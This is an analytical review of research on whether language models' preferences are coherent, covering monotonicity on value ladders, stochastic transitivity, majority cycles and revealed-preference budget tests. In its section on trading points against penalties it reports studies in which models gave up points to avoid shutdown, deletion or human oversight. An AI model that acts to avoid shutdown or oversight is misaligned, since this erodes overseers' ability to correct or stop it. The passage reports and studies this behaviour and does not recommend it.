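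Opus 4.6 seems to benefit from this. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves never fell, but only 58.0% had a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. At least 22% of its curves therefore never fell but also had no significant upward trend, so they were flat or nearly so. Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curve as notably flat. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning shows the opposite pattern: 86.1% of its curves had a significant upward trend, but only 25.3% never fell. Its choices respond to the ladders more often than those of Opus, even though it ranks far below Opus on the main measure.

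### Twenty answers that amount to two

The 27% calculation assumes independent answers, but at temperature zero a model that answers without reasoning usually gives the same answer to the same prompt. The 20 trials therefore amount to about two observations, one for each order of the options, and most win rates should be 0%, 50% or 100%. Models that reason may vary more, because small rounding differences can change the reasoning that leads to the final answer.

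When the model gives the same answer every time a prompt is repeated, sampling noise can hardly explain a dip. But the wording of each step can make the model slightly more or less likely to choose it for reasons unrelated to the property on the ladder, and repeating the prompt does not average this out. If the choice probabilities across many possible wordings rose from 0.2 to 0.8, and the two orders behaved like two independent draws, a curve would pass only about 14% of the time.

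Whether such dips count as incoherence depends on what we want to know. If we are predicting a model's next choice, we will be wrong whether or not the dip is a lasting reversal. But a lasting reversal has to survive rewording, and we can't test that here because each step on these ladders had only one wording.

A dip also has to cross 50% to create a cycle. If a model prefers the fifth step to the fourth when asked directly, a cycle requires it to choose the fourth step over the alligator more than 50% of the time and the fifth less than 50% of the time. If the rate falls from 90% to 70%, the model still prefers both steps to the alligator, so no money pump can exploit the dip. At temperature zero, a fall from 100% to 50% usually means that the answer changed in only one of the two orders, so the choice now depends on the order of the options.

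Ajayi and colleagues present a dip as part of a cycle but do not report how many dips cross 50%. The strict test treats all dips alike, however small and whether or not they cross 50%. Their example of a failed curve falls from 0.50 to 0.48, a smaller change than 20 trials can register. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 10,000 independent answers per step.

### Other measures of order

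Because the strict test is so unforgiving, Ajayi and colleagues describe several others:

| Measure | What it checks | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity | Whether the win rate never falls | 59.5% of curves |
| Isotonic *R*² | How closely the best one-directional curve fits the win rates | 0.932 |
| Jonckheere–Terpstra test | Whether choices show an overall upward trend | 77.2% of curves |
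| Held-out prediction | Whether the step helps to predict choices left out of the fit | AUC of 0.918, against 0.664 with shuffled steps |
| Erratic flips | Whether the preference switches sides more than once | None given |
| Bootstrap probability | How often simulated repeats of the curve never fall | None given |
| Non-overlapping intervals | Whether a step is clearly below the one before it | None given |

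Isotonic regression smooths out dips by averaging the steps that are out of order. *R*² is the share of the variation in the original curve that the smoothed curve explains. It averages about 0.27 for seven random numbers, so 0.932 is strong evidence that most curves are close to monotone. But Ajayi and colleagues fit both a rising and a falling curve and keep the better fit, so a falling curve can also have a high *R*².

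The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks the direction of the trend. For each pair of steps, it counts how often the model picked the ladder option at the higher step but not at the lower one, and how often it did the reverse. A significant result means the overall trend is upward, even if there are some dips.

Treating identical repeats as independent makes this test overstate the significance of a trend. Suppose the ladder option loses every trial at the first six steps, then wins in one of the two orders at the seventh. The upward trend is 4.9 standard errors from zero if all 20 trials per step count as independent, but only 1.5, which is not significant, if each order counts as one observation.

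For held-out prediction, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the comparisons. It predicted the model's choice from the step and the fixed alternative:

$$P(\text{ladder option}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[\alpha+\beta(t-4)+\gamma_c]\right)}$$

Here *t* is the step number, from 1 to 7, β is its effect, and γ_c lets some alternatives be harder to beat than others. They then measured how well the fit predicted the other 20% of trials, using the AUC. This is the chance that a trial in which the model picked the ladder option gets a higher prediction than one in which it didn't. Some of this accuracy comes from knowing the alternative, so they shuffled the step numbers 200 times and repeated the fit each time. For about 95% of the ladders, predictions were significantly better with the real steps than with shuffled ones.

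These results show that models respond to the ladders, but they don't rule out many small dips. The appendix measures come closer to separating dips from noise, but unfortunately Ajayi and colleagues define them without reporting results. The measures also have problems.

The bootstrap simulates 2,000 new curves from the observed win rates and counts how many never fall. A share below 50% suggests "genuine non-monotonicity". But if the observed win rates exactly matched the orderly curve from 0.2 to 0.8, only about 19% of the simulated curves would never fall, so the rule would wrongly suggest a violation.

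The interval measure has the opposite problem: it can miss real violations. It counts a violation only when the higher of two neighboring steps has the lower win rate and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. With 20 independent trials per step, a win rate of 50% would have to drop to 5% at the next step to count as a violation.

Erratic flips are the most relevant to cycles. The researchers mark each step as significantly above 50%, significantly below 50% or neither, then count how often the curve switches between above and below. A curve with two or more switches is erratic, and at least one of those switches must go the wrong way. But a curve that starts above 50% and ends below it switches only once, so this measure would miss the clearest preference for less.

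A better count would include every fall from significantly above 50% to significantly below it, using answers to several wordings of each step. The model would also have to prefer the higher step to the lower one when asked to choose between them directly. Those cases would be real cycles, and researchers could retest them with new wordings to see whether they last.

### How the researchers answer the charge of noise

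Ajayi and colleagues give several reasons to think the dips are more than noise. One is that the models choose decisively, with win rates near 0 or 1 rather than 0.5. But sampling at temperature zero produces such win rates however weak the preference is.

They also argue that noise would spread the failures evenly across topics, whereas religion and personal freedom did much worse than life and species. They suggest that the models are reproducing genuine disagreements in their training data. That may be right, but noise can also affect topics unevenly. It causes more dips when neighboring steps are close in value, or when the ladder and the alternative are closely matched. A topic with smaller improvements between steps would therefore do worse even with the same amount of noise. The small number of ladders further weakens the comparison.

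Their main argument is that models which clearly follow the ladders should not also have dips. Low monotonicity would be unsurprising if the steps made no difference to a model, but most curves have a significant upward trend. This rules out random choice, but not noise around an orderly preference, which would produce both a clear trend and local dips.

In an extreme case, only 10.1% of GLM-4.5 Base's curves passed the strict test, although its isotonic *R*² was 0.964. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test found a significant trend in the right direction in 87.4% of its curves, which conflicts with Ajayi and colleagues' explanation that the model had a strong trend in the wrong direction. The scoring may be a better explanation. The researchers scored this model by its log-probabilities instead of counting its answers. If they used the probabilities as win rates, a dip of a tenth of a percentage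 point would make a curve fail, while the other models had many tied win rates, which pass. The low score may therefore have more to do with rounding than with base models being superpositions of many personas, although the researchers present it in their slides as strong support for that view.

### Size and reasoning

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models are more coherent. Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern within the GPT-5.4 family. Without reasoning, the strict score rose from 25.3% for Nano to 54.1% for Mini, then fell to 41.3% for the full model. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0%, slightly higher than the full GPT-5.4 even when GPT-5.4 could reason. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, might make the smaller model more coherent.

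When the models chose directly between two steps of the same ladder, Nano was right 95.8% of the time, Mini 98.4% and the full model 99.0%. The order was the same with reasoning. Larger models in this family therefore recognized the better option more often. The strict score may not reflect this because it also depends on flat curves and wording effects.

The effect of reasoning is mixed as well. Six models took the test with reasoning off and on:

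| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise | Correct direct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% | 95.8% → 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% | 98.4% → 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% | 99.0% → 99.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% | 98.8% → 98.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% | 97.7% → 94.2% |
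| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% | 98.6% → 97.5% |

Reasoning raised the strict score in five models, by a wide margin in the GPT-5.4 family, but lowered it by almost nine points in GLM-4.5-Hybrid. It also made direct choices slightly less accurate in all three models outside the GPT-5.4 family. The comparison between families is uneven because the GPT-5.4 models were limited to 150 or 200 output tokens when reasoning, and the others to 3,000.

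Significant upward trends became less common in all six models. If reasoning leads a model to always choose the alternative, or always choose the ladder option, whatever the step, more curves will be flat and the strict score will rise even if the model is no better at telling the steps apart. This can't fully explain the results for the GPT-5.4 models, since their direct choices also improved and the held-out predictions became more accurate. But it means the 33-point gain for Nano probably overstates how much reasoning improved its preferences.

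Other studies offer more support for an effect of size. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices (correlation −0.67). Some of this came from weaker models that strongly favored one position. Without them, the correlation was −0.60 and a rank correlation was no longer significant. When the choices were between work tasks, removing such models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for judging how a model behaves, but cycles caused by favoring one position are little evidence of how the model ranks the options.

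*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it tested models from a single family, Qwen 3, in six sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models answered reworded questions more consistently, and reasoning also helped, though many answers still changed with the wording. The questions had correct answers, so the results concern reliability in general rather than preferences, but they suggest that larger models should have fewer dips caused by wording.

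### Trading points against penalties

The rising amounts can also be of something unpleasant, such as pain. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), models played a game in which either the highest-scoring move came with a stated amount of pain or a lower-scoring move came with a stated amount of pleasure. In at least one version of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models mostly gave up points once the pain or pleasure passed a certain intensity. Some models took "extremely mild" pain to be severe, possibly because of the word "extremely", so a model may not rank even a simple scale of adjectives in the intended order.

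*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes that might matter to an AI. A model could pick 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points, and the stated goal was to get as many as possible. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as human oversight, a shutdown or a chance of deletion. In the sixth, picking 2 brought free time. The penalty or reward ranged from 0 to 10, and the researchers collected 50 answers at each level.

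In 23 of the 48 combinations of eight models and six versions, the size of the penalty or reward significantly affected how often the model picked 3. All 23 effects went in the expected direction, so no model significantly preferred more of a penalty or less free time. This is good evidence that the models had orderly preferences wherever they responded to the amount.

Mikaelson and colleagues nevertheless judged only 5 of the 48 combinations to be coherent. A coherent curve had to show a significant and fairly large effect and could not reverse direction at any of its eleven levels. A single dip made the pattern "unstable". They classed another 17 combinations as weak trade-offs, although many of these showed large changes. The range was at least 70 percentage points in 11 of the 17, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices changed by 100 points between the extremes as the capability restriction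 grew.

Like strict monotonicity, the requirement can fail because of sampling noise alone. Suppose a model's true probability of picking 3 falls in equal steps from 95% to 5%. With 50 independent answers at each level, at least about 71% of observed curves would contain a reversal and so miss the coherent category, even though the underlying trade-off is smooth.

The remaining 26 combinations had no detectable trade-off. In many of them the model's choices barely changed, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's didn't change in any version. A model that always picks 3 is following its instruction to maximize points, and its preferences are consistent if none of the penalties matters enough to outweigh the points. Ajayi and colleagues would have passed a flat curve, whereas Mikaelson and colleagues count it as lacking a preference structure. In either study, a flat curve doesn't show whether the model prefers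 a smaller penalty.

In the clearest cases, the models switched at very different thresholds. Claude Opus 4.1 stopped picking 3 as soon as there was any chance of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched when the chance reached about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the only smooth trade-off, when the penalty was capability restrictions. However, the prompt for that version mistakenly described the ends of the scale as no shutdown and the longest shutdown imaginable, so it is unclear which penalty the model was weighing.

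A model might also avoid shutdown only because it expects to earn more points later. To check this, the researchers told the models that they were in the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, with its switching point falling from 7.3 to 3.8, although oversight posed no threat to its score. So a small change in the prompt can move the switching point a long way even when the order of the levels stays the same. Mikaelson and colleagues concede that the boundaries between their categories are somewhat arbitrary.

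### A measure that allows for noise

A researcher can measure how much of a curve's movement goes the wrong way, rather than failing the curve for any dip. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) includes such a measure among four tests of whether a model's decisions form a coherent policy. The other three test whether decisions stay the same under paraphrase, whether they are decisive rather than close to coin flips, and whether the model rejects an option that everyone involved considers worse.

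One experiment placed nine models in three simulated jobs, each ending in a yes-or-no decision. In one job, the model had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. The extra cost rose over five levels, from an insignificant fee to half of the customer's monthly pension. Each level had five paraphrases, with 100 answers sampled for each at a temperature of 0.7.

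Let *p̄*ⱼ be the share of yes decisions at level *j*, averaged over the paraphrases. The total movement *T* and the net movement *N* are

$$T = \sum_{j=1}^{4}|\bar{p}_{j+1}-\bar{p}_j|, \qquad N = |\bar{p}_5-\bar{p}_1|$$

If the curve never turns back, *T* equals *N*. The monotonicity score is

$$M = \frac{N}{T-E}$$

where *E* is the excess movement that sampling noise would produce on average if the true rate were the same at every level. If *T* − *N* is no larger than *E*, the score is 1. (There is also a small minimum allowance for rates close to 0 or 1.)

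Suppose the rates are 90%, 70%, 40%, 10% and 20%. The total movement is 0.9, the net movement is 0.7, and *E* is about 0.06, which gives a score of 0.84. If the last rate were 12%, the rise at the end would be within the allowance, and the score would be 1. Both curves would fail the strict test.

Models did well by this measure. Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 was an exception, as its recommendations became less common up to the fourth level and then more common at the fifth.

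The score is generous in some ways. It gives steep curves a noise allowance based on a flat curve, although noise would rarely make a steep curve turn back. It also accepts movement in either direction, because Libert and colleagues did not want to assume which decision was right. A model that recommended the plan more often as it became less affordable could therefore score 1. Accepting either direction suits contested moral choices, but a test with money would need to require the right one.

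Averaging over paraphrases also hides much variation. At a single level, paraphrasing alone changed the share of yes decisions by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had a difference of more than 50 points in at least one job. If Libert and colleagues had used just one wording per level, different at each level, many of these differences would have looked like reversals. The ladders in *Incoherent Values?* have this design, because every step is a different text.

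## Looking for cycles across many comparisons

A ladder test compares each amount with one other option at a time. If researchers instead ask about every pair on a list, they get a table of win rates that they can check for cycles. Sampling noise alone will produce some cycles, so they also need to know how inconsistent an orderly but noisy model could look.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

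Suppose a model picks a car over a horse 80% of the time, and the horse over a kayak 70% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick the car over the kayak at least 50% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the higher of the first two figures. In general, whenever *P*(*x* ≻ *y*) and *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) are both at least 1/2, the two conditions are

$$\text{weak: } P(x \succ z) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{strong: } P(x \succ z) \geq \max\{P(x \succ y),\,P(y \succ z)\}$$

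If the model picks the car over the kayak 60% of the time, it meets the weak condition but not the strong one. If it picks the car only 40% of the time, it fails both, and its majority choices form a cycle.

The strong condition holds if every option has a place on a single scale and the noise is the same for all of them, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The car is then further from the kayak than from the horse, so mistakes should be rarer when comparing the car with the kayak. Without equal noise there is little reason to expect this. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) shows that even a chooser who is as rational as possible by the paper's standard can violate the strong condition.

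### The debate about human cycles

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people have cyclic preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported consistent and predictable cycles in choices between five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighboring gambles had such similar chances of winning that people might choose by the prize, but the difference in chances between the first and last was hard to ignore. Eight people chose between each pair 20 times. Tversky had selected them from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles.

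Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a majority cycle doesn't show that anyone ever had cyclic preferences. They give the example of an academic adviser who always chooses the nearest meeting place but teaches in a different building each day:

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
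| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

The adviser prefers the alumni center to the library on two days out of three, and prefers the library to the coffee shop and the coffee shop to the alumni center just as often. The majority choices form a cycle even though the adviser follows a consistent ranking every day.

Such a mixture of rankings has limits of its own. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements *x* ≻ *y*, *y* ≻ *z* and *z* ≻ *x*, so their probabilities in any mixture add up to at most 2. Replacing *P*(*z* ≻ *x*) with 1 − *P*(*x* ≻ *z*) gives the triangle inequality:

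$$P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - P(x \succ z) \leq 1$$

With five options or fewer, a table of choice probabilities can come from a mixture of rankings exactly when every triple satisfies this inequality.

Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight participants violated the inequality at least once, but only one did so by more than chance would explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students who had not been preselected, using three sets of gambles. Only 2 of the 54 tables showed a significant violation, both from the same student, and a 5% false-alarm rate could produce that many.

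They also warn against simply counting cycles, because the count depends on which pair is reversed. If the numbers from 0 to 101 are otherwise ranked by size, putting 0 above 2 creates one cycle, but putting 0 above 101 creates 100.

A test that starts by assuming transitivity can miss violations if it has too little data. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect about 77% of randomly chosen alternatives. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) proposes a test that starts by assuming intransitivity, so a significant result supports transitivity.

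Researchers still debate whether people's violations of transitivity are genuine or just noise. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times and choice frequencies to separate preferences from noise in two datasets. They concluded that a substantial proportion of violations were genuine and that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could account for them.

### Ten Llama models choosing between gambles

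Davis-Stober later applied the same ideas to language models. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of five gambles taken from human experiments. They wrote each question in six formats, with the chance of winning written as "7/24" or "29.17%", for example. In every format, each model chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, ten in each order, for a total of 60,000 choices.

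The researchers compared two models of transitive choice, weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings, with an unrestricted model that allowed any choice probabilities. For each comparison they calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another. They counted a violation when the Bayes factor in favor of the unrestricted model exceeded about 3.2.

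Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors showed a violation, ten of the mixture and one of weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Song and colleagues suggest that this extra training may have caused the violations.

Base models could also have passed by ignoring the gambles. A model that always answered "1" would choose each gamble in exactly 10 of its 20 trials. Choice probabilities of 50% are well within the range that a mixture of rankings allows, and such a mixture can produce only about 5% of all possible tables, so the Bayes factor would be close to its maximum of about 20. The result for weak transitivity would be inconclusive. The base models' results consistently favored the mixture, so some of their apparent orderliness may have come from position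 effects or guessing.

Choices that clearly respond to the options can be transitive too. Buchanan and Foster found that their twelve models' choices between portfolios were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. By contrast, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of transitivity and other axioms, with fewer violations when models used more tokens for reasoning.

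### Seven models and four longer lists

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion in a much larger test, reported in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four lists of 50 items. Two tasks had correct answers (which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). The other two asked which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The models came from the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen families and had 7 billion to 35 billion parameters.

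Each list has 1,225 pairs. The researchers asked about every pair repeatedly in four wordings and both orders, and labeled the options with random letters. They then ranked the items by their average win rate and calculated how far each table fell short of strong transitivity:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\left(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\right)$$

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the win rate of item *i* against item *j*, and *T* contains every triple of items, with the items in each triple ordered from highest to lowest average win rate. In the earlier example, where the car beats the kayak only 60% of the time, the triple contributes 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

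Noise makes *D* positive even for an orderly model, so Chawla and colleagues had to estimate how large it would normally be:

1. They fitted a rising curve that predicts the win rate for a pair from the gap between the two items' average win rates.
2. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 tables, with as many answers for each pair as in the real data.
3. They counted how often a simulated *D* was at least as large as the real one.

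The real *D* was significantly too large in nearly all combinations of model and task. The excess remained when the researchers checked each wording and order separately. Its typical size ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 0.092 for OLMo 3 on the runaway-car dilemmas. With this much data, even a trivial inconsistency can be statistically significant.

Checking each order separately rules out some effects of mixing conditions but leaves position effects in place. Suppose a model gives $600,000, $700,000 and $800,000 scores of 0, 2 and 4 logits, and adds 3 to whichever sum is listed first. If the smaller sum always comes first, the model picks $600,000 over $700,000 and $700,000 over $800,000, each 73% of the time. It also picks $800,000 over $600,000 at the same rate, which completes a cycle. Averaging the two orders restores the correct ranking, with the model picking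 $800,000 over $600,000 in 87% of comparisons.

The main analysis combines both orders equally, so a constant position effect can't explain its results, but it also combines the four wordings. Averaging the two orders within each wording would control for both position and wording.

### Which findings survive unequal noise

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single set of preferences, however noisy, can explain the inconsistencies. Their claim that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity holds only under their narrow definition, which requires the noise to have the same distribution for every option. Thurstone's model is also a random utility model, but it allows some options to be noisier than others.

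Three options could have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. By Thurstone's formula, the first would beat the second almost every time and the second would beat the third 54% of the time, but the first would beat the third only 58% of the time. Strong transitivity would require that last figure to be nearly 100%. In a longer list where the second option has a higher average win rate than the third, this triple would add 0.42 to the sum in *D*, even though the options have a fixed order of average value and satisfy weak transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, so the test doesn't refute the kind of model they fitted, although Chawla and colleagues name that kind of model as one of their targets.

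The simulated tables are even more restrictive because they assume that the rate at which one item beats another depends only on the gap between their average win rates. This follows only approximately from equal noise. Rejecting the tables could therefore mean that there is no single ordering, that some items are noisier than others, or that the approximation is poor.

Cycles in which every choice is a clear majority are harder to explain away. How much they rule out depends on the size of the majorities, assuming that the probabilities are balanced over both orders and that there are enough answers to exclude sampling noise:

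| Every choice in a three-option cycle wins more than | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|
| 50% | One fixed value per option with independent, symmetric noise, equal or unequal |
| 62% | Any noise that affects each option independently |
| 67% | Any mixture of consistent rankings |

The second row is there because lopsided noise can produce a cycle by itself. Suppose one option's utility is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9, a second option's 1, 6 or 8, and a third's 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, yet the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. This is called the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on the same principle and found that a cycle could be people's most common pattern of choice.

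Chawla and colleagues describe one majority cycle. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Unequal symmetric noise can't produce this cycle. But a list of 50 items has 19,600 triples, so a single example is weak evidence of how common such cycles are. The paper's published figures cover violations of the strong condition and a related one, but don't include a count of majority cycles.

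Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested weak transitivity directly in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two moral violations was worse, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats or a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike. Each table of comparisons covered violations of seven moral principles. Each model had 12 tables, from six sets of examples in two orders.

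Majority cycles appeared in 24 of the 60 tables. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities from the models instead of counting answers, so sampling noise can't have caused the cycles. But they analyzed the two orders separately, which lets position effects create cycles, as the example with three sums of money shows. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the set of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases.

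When the researchers averaged over both orders and all six sets, four of the five models had no majority cycles. Llama 4 still had them in 11 of its 35 triples. Averaging may have hidden real cycles as well as position effects, because it combined different examples of each principle. Averaging over only the two orders would have been more informative.

### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from several consistent orderings, much like the adviser's choices on different days. They point out that models learn from millions of authors with incompatible values, and call a language model a "parliament of thoughts".

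In their mathematical version, the model draws ordering *k* with probability π_k each time it answers. With probability ω_k it then picks at random, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with that ordering's scores θ_k:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\omega_k}{2}+(1-\omega_k)\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta_{xk}-\theta_{yk}))}\right]$$

This is a random utility model in Wasson and colleagues' broad sense, which includes every mixture of orderings. If no such model could fit the data, the proposed explanation would fail too.

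The researchers allowed up to five orderings and calculated the effective number of orderings, which is 2 when two are equally common and lower when one of them dominates. In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced essentially one ordering. The highest effective numbers were 4.89, for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the runaway-car dilemmas, and 4.86, for OLMo 3 on city populations. Both are close to the maximum of five, where the method had trouble recovering the right answer from simulated data.

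For comparison, they fitted the mixture to human answers to the same dilemmas. The most common ordering, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 had only one ordering, which resembled the first. The human answers came from many people, so the different orderings may belong to different people, whereas a language model's orderings all come from one system.

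Multiple orderings don't explain all of the excess inconsistency. Gemma 4's typical excess on these dilemmas was 0.033, higher than the 0.026 for GPT-OSS 20B, yet the fitted number of orderings was one for Gemma 4 and nearly four for GPT-OSS 20B. Unequal noise or quirks of particular pairs may explain Gemma 4's result.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether the extra orderings were useful by splitting the pairs into five groups and predicting the answers in each group from the other four. In most cases, the mixture matched or beat both a plain Bradley–Terry model and one with added random answers. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway-car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. This is good evidence that a single ordering with equal noise misses a predictable pattern in the answers. It is weaker evidence that the missing part is a second ordering, because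 neither of the other models allowed unequal noise. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't separate multiple orderings from noise that affects several items together.

The inconsistency appears in factual tasks as well as in judgments about values. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it 3rd in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its most common ordering. Strong transitivity failed in 13.8% of triples involving Denver, compared with an average of 5.7%. The model seems to have conflicting information about the city's size. In a moral task, similarly conflicting information about what an outcome involves could look like a conflict of values.

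Wasson and colleagues tested the mixture explanation without fitting a particular formula. Only 13 of their 60 tables could have come from any mixture of rankings, while 36 satisfied weak transitivity. Their test keeps the two orders separate and is very strict for a decisive model. If *x* beats *y* and *y* beats *z* 99.9% of the time, then *x* must beat *z* at least 99.8% of the time, so a model that chooses *x* over *z* 99% of the time fails. The low pass rate is a reason to doubt that mixtures explain everything, but it doesn't show that most of the failures were large.

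### What several orderings would imply for money

A mixture of orderings works like the random preference model. If every ordering puts $800,000 above $600,000, the language model chooses the smaller sum only by mistake. Chawla and colleagues didn't test this because they used only dilemmas with one person on each side, to exclude differences in number.

The triangle inequality extends the point to ladders. Let A be $600,000, A+ be $800,000 and B be the apartment. Rearranging the inequality gives

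$$P(A \succ B)-P(A^+ \succ B) \leq 1-P(A^+ \succ A)$$

The left side is the fall in the win rate against the apartment when the sum increases, and the right side is the chance of choosing the smaller sum in a direct comparison. If the model chooses $800,000 over $600,000 99.8% of the time, the win rate can fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. This limit also applies to Thurstone's model, whatever the variances. In the earlier example of unequal noise, the win rate could fall from nearly 100% to 73% only because the model chose the larger sum in 54% of direct comparisons.

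This makes it hard to attribute many of the dips on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders to unequal noise or multiple orderings. Their models chose the better of two steps 97.3% of the time, which would limit the average fall between two steps to about 2.7 points. But a single changed answer at temperature zero can lower a win rate by 50 points. Position effects and the wording of individual questions are more likely causes, because they can change a model's choice from one question to the next even if its ranking of the steps stays the same.

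A mixture could produce larger dips if one of its orderings ranked less above more, for instance because the model sometimes read the sums as debts. But that would also show up in direct choices.

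## Dividing a budget between goods

In the tests so far, a model picks one option from a short list. Economists often give the chooser a budget instead, let it decide how much of each good to buy, and change the prices between rounds. Each answer counts as choosing that bundle over every other one the budget could have bought, so a few dozen answers provide a great many comparisons.

### Two purchases that contradict each other

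Suppose a model has $100 a week to spend on meat and tomatoes. The figures below scale up an example from *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021).

| Week | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | What the model buys | Cost of the other week's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 per kg | $10 per kg | 4 kg of meat, 8 kg of tomatoes | $50 |
| 2 | $10 per kg | $5 per kg | 10 kg of meat | $80 |

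In week 1, the model could have bought the 10 kg of meat and had $50 left, but it chose the mixture. In week 2, it could have bought the mixture and had $20 left, but it chose the meat. A model with a stable preference for more of both goods would not make both choices.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids such contradictions. Let *x*ₜ be the bundle the model buys in round *t*, and *p*ₜ the prices, so that *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ is what bundle *x*ₛ would have cost in round *t*. Economists call *x*ₜ directly revealed preferred to *x*ₛ if the model could have afforded *x*ₛ when it bought *x*ₜ. They write *x*ₜ *R* *x*ₛ if a chain of such comparisons leads from one to the other. GARP then requires

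$$x_t\,R\,x_s \;\Rightarrow\; p_s\cdot x_t \geq p_s\cdot x_s$$

If the choices rank *x*ₜ at least as high as *x*ₛ, then *x*ₜ must not have cost less than *x*ₛ when the model bought *x*ₛ. A violation is a cycle, like those in pairwise choices, but with only two goods it can always be found in some pair of rounds.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that rises with every good explains all of them. An equivalent condition is that there are numbers *u*ₜ and λₜ > 0 for which every pair of rounds satisfies

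$$u_s-u_t \leq \lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$$

Here *u*ₜ is the utility of the bundle bought in round *t*, and λₜ is roughly the utility of an extra dollar in that round. In the example, the inequalities are *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −50λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −20λ₂. Adding them gives 0 on the left and a negative number on the right, so no utility function fits these purchases.

One small contradiction is enough to violate GARP, so researchers usually report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. It counts a comparison only if the other bundle would have cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the model spent:

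$$p_t\cdot x_s \leq e\,p_t\cdot x_t$$

The index is the highest *e*, up to 1, below which no contradictions remain. In the example it is 0.8, because at any lower *e* the $80 comparison no longer counts and the cycle breaks.

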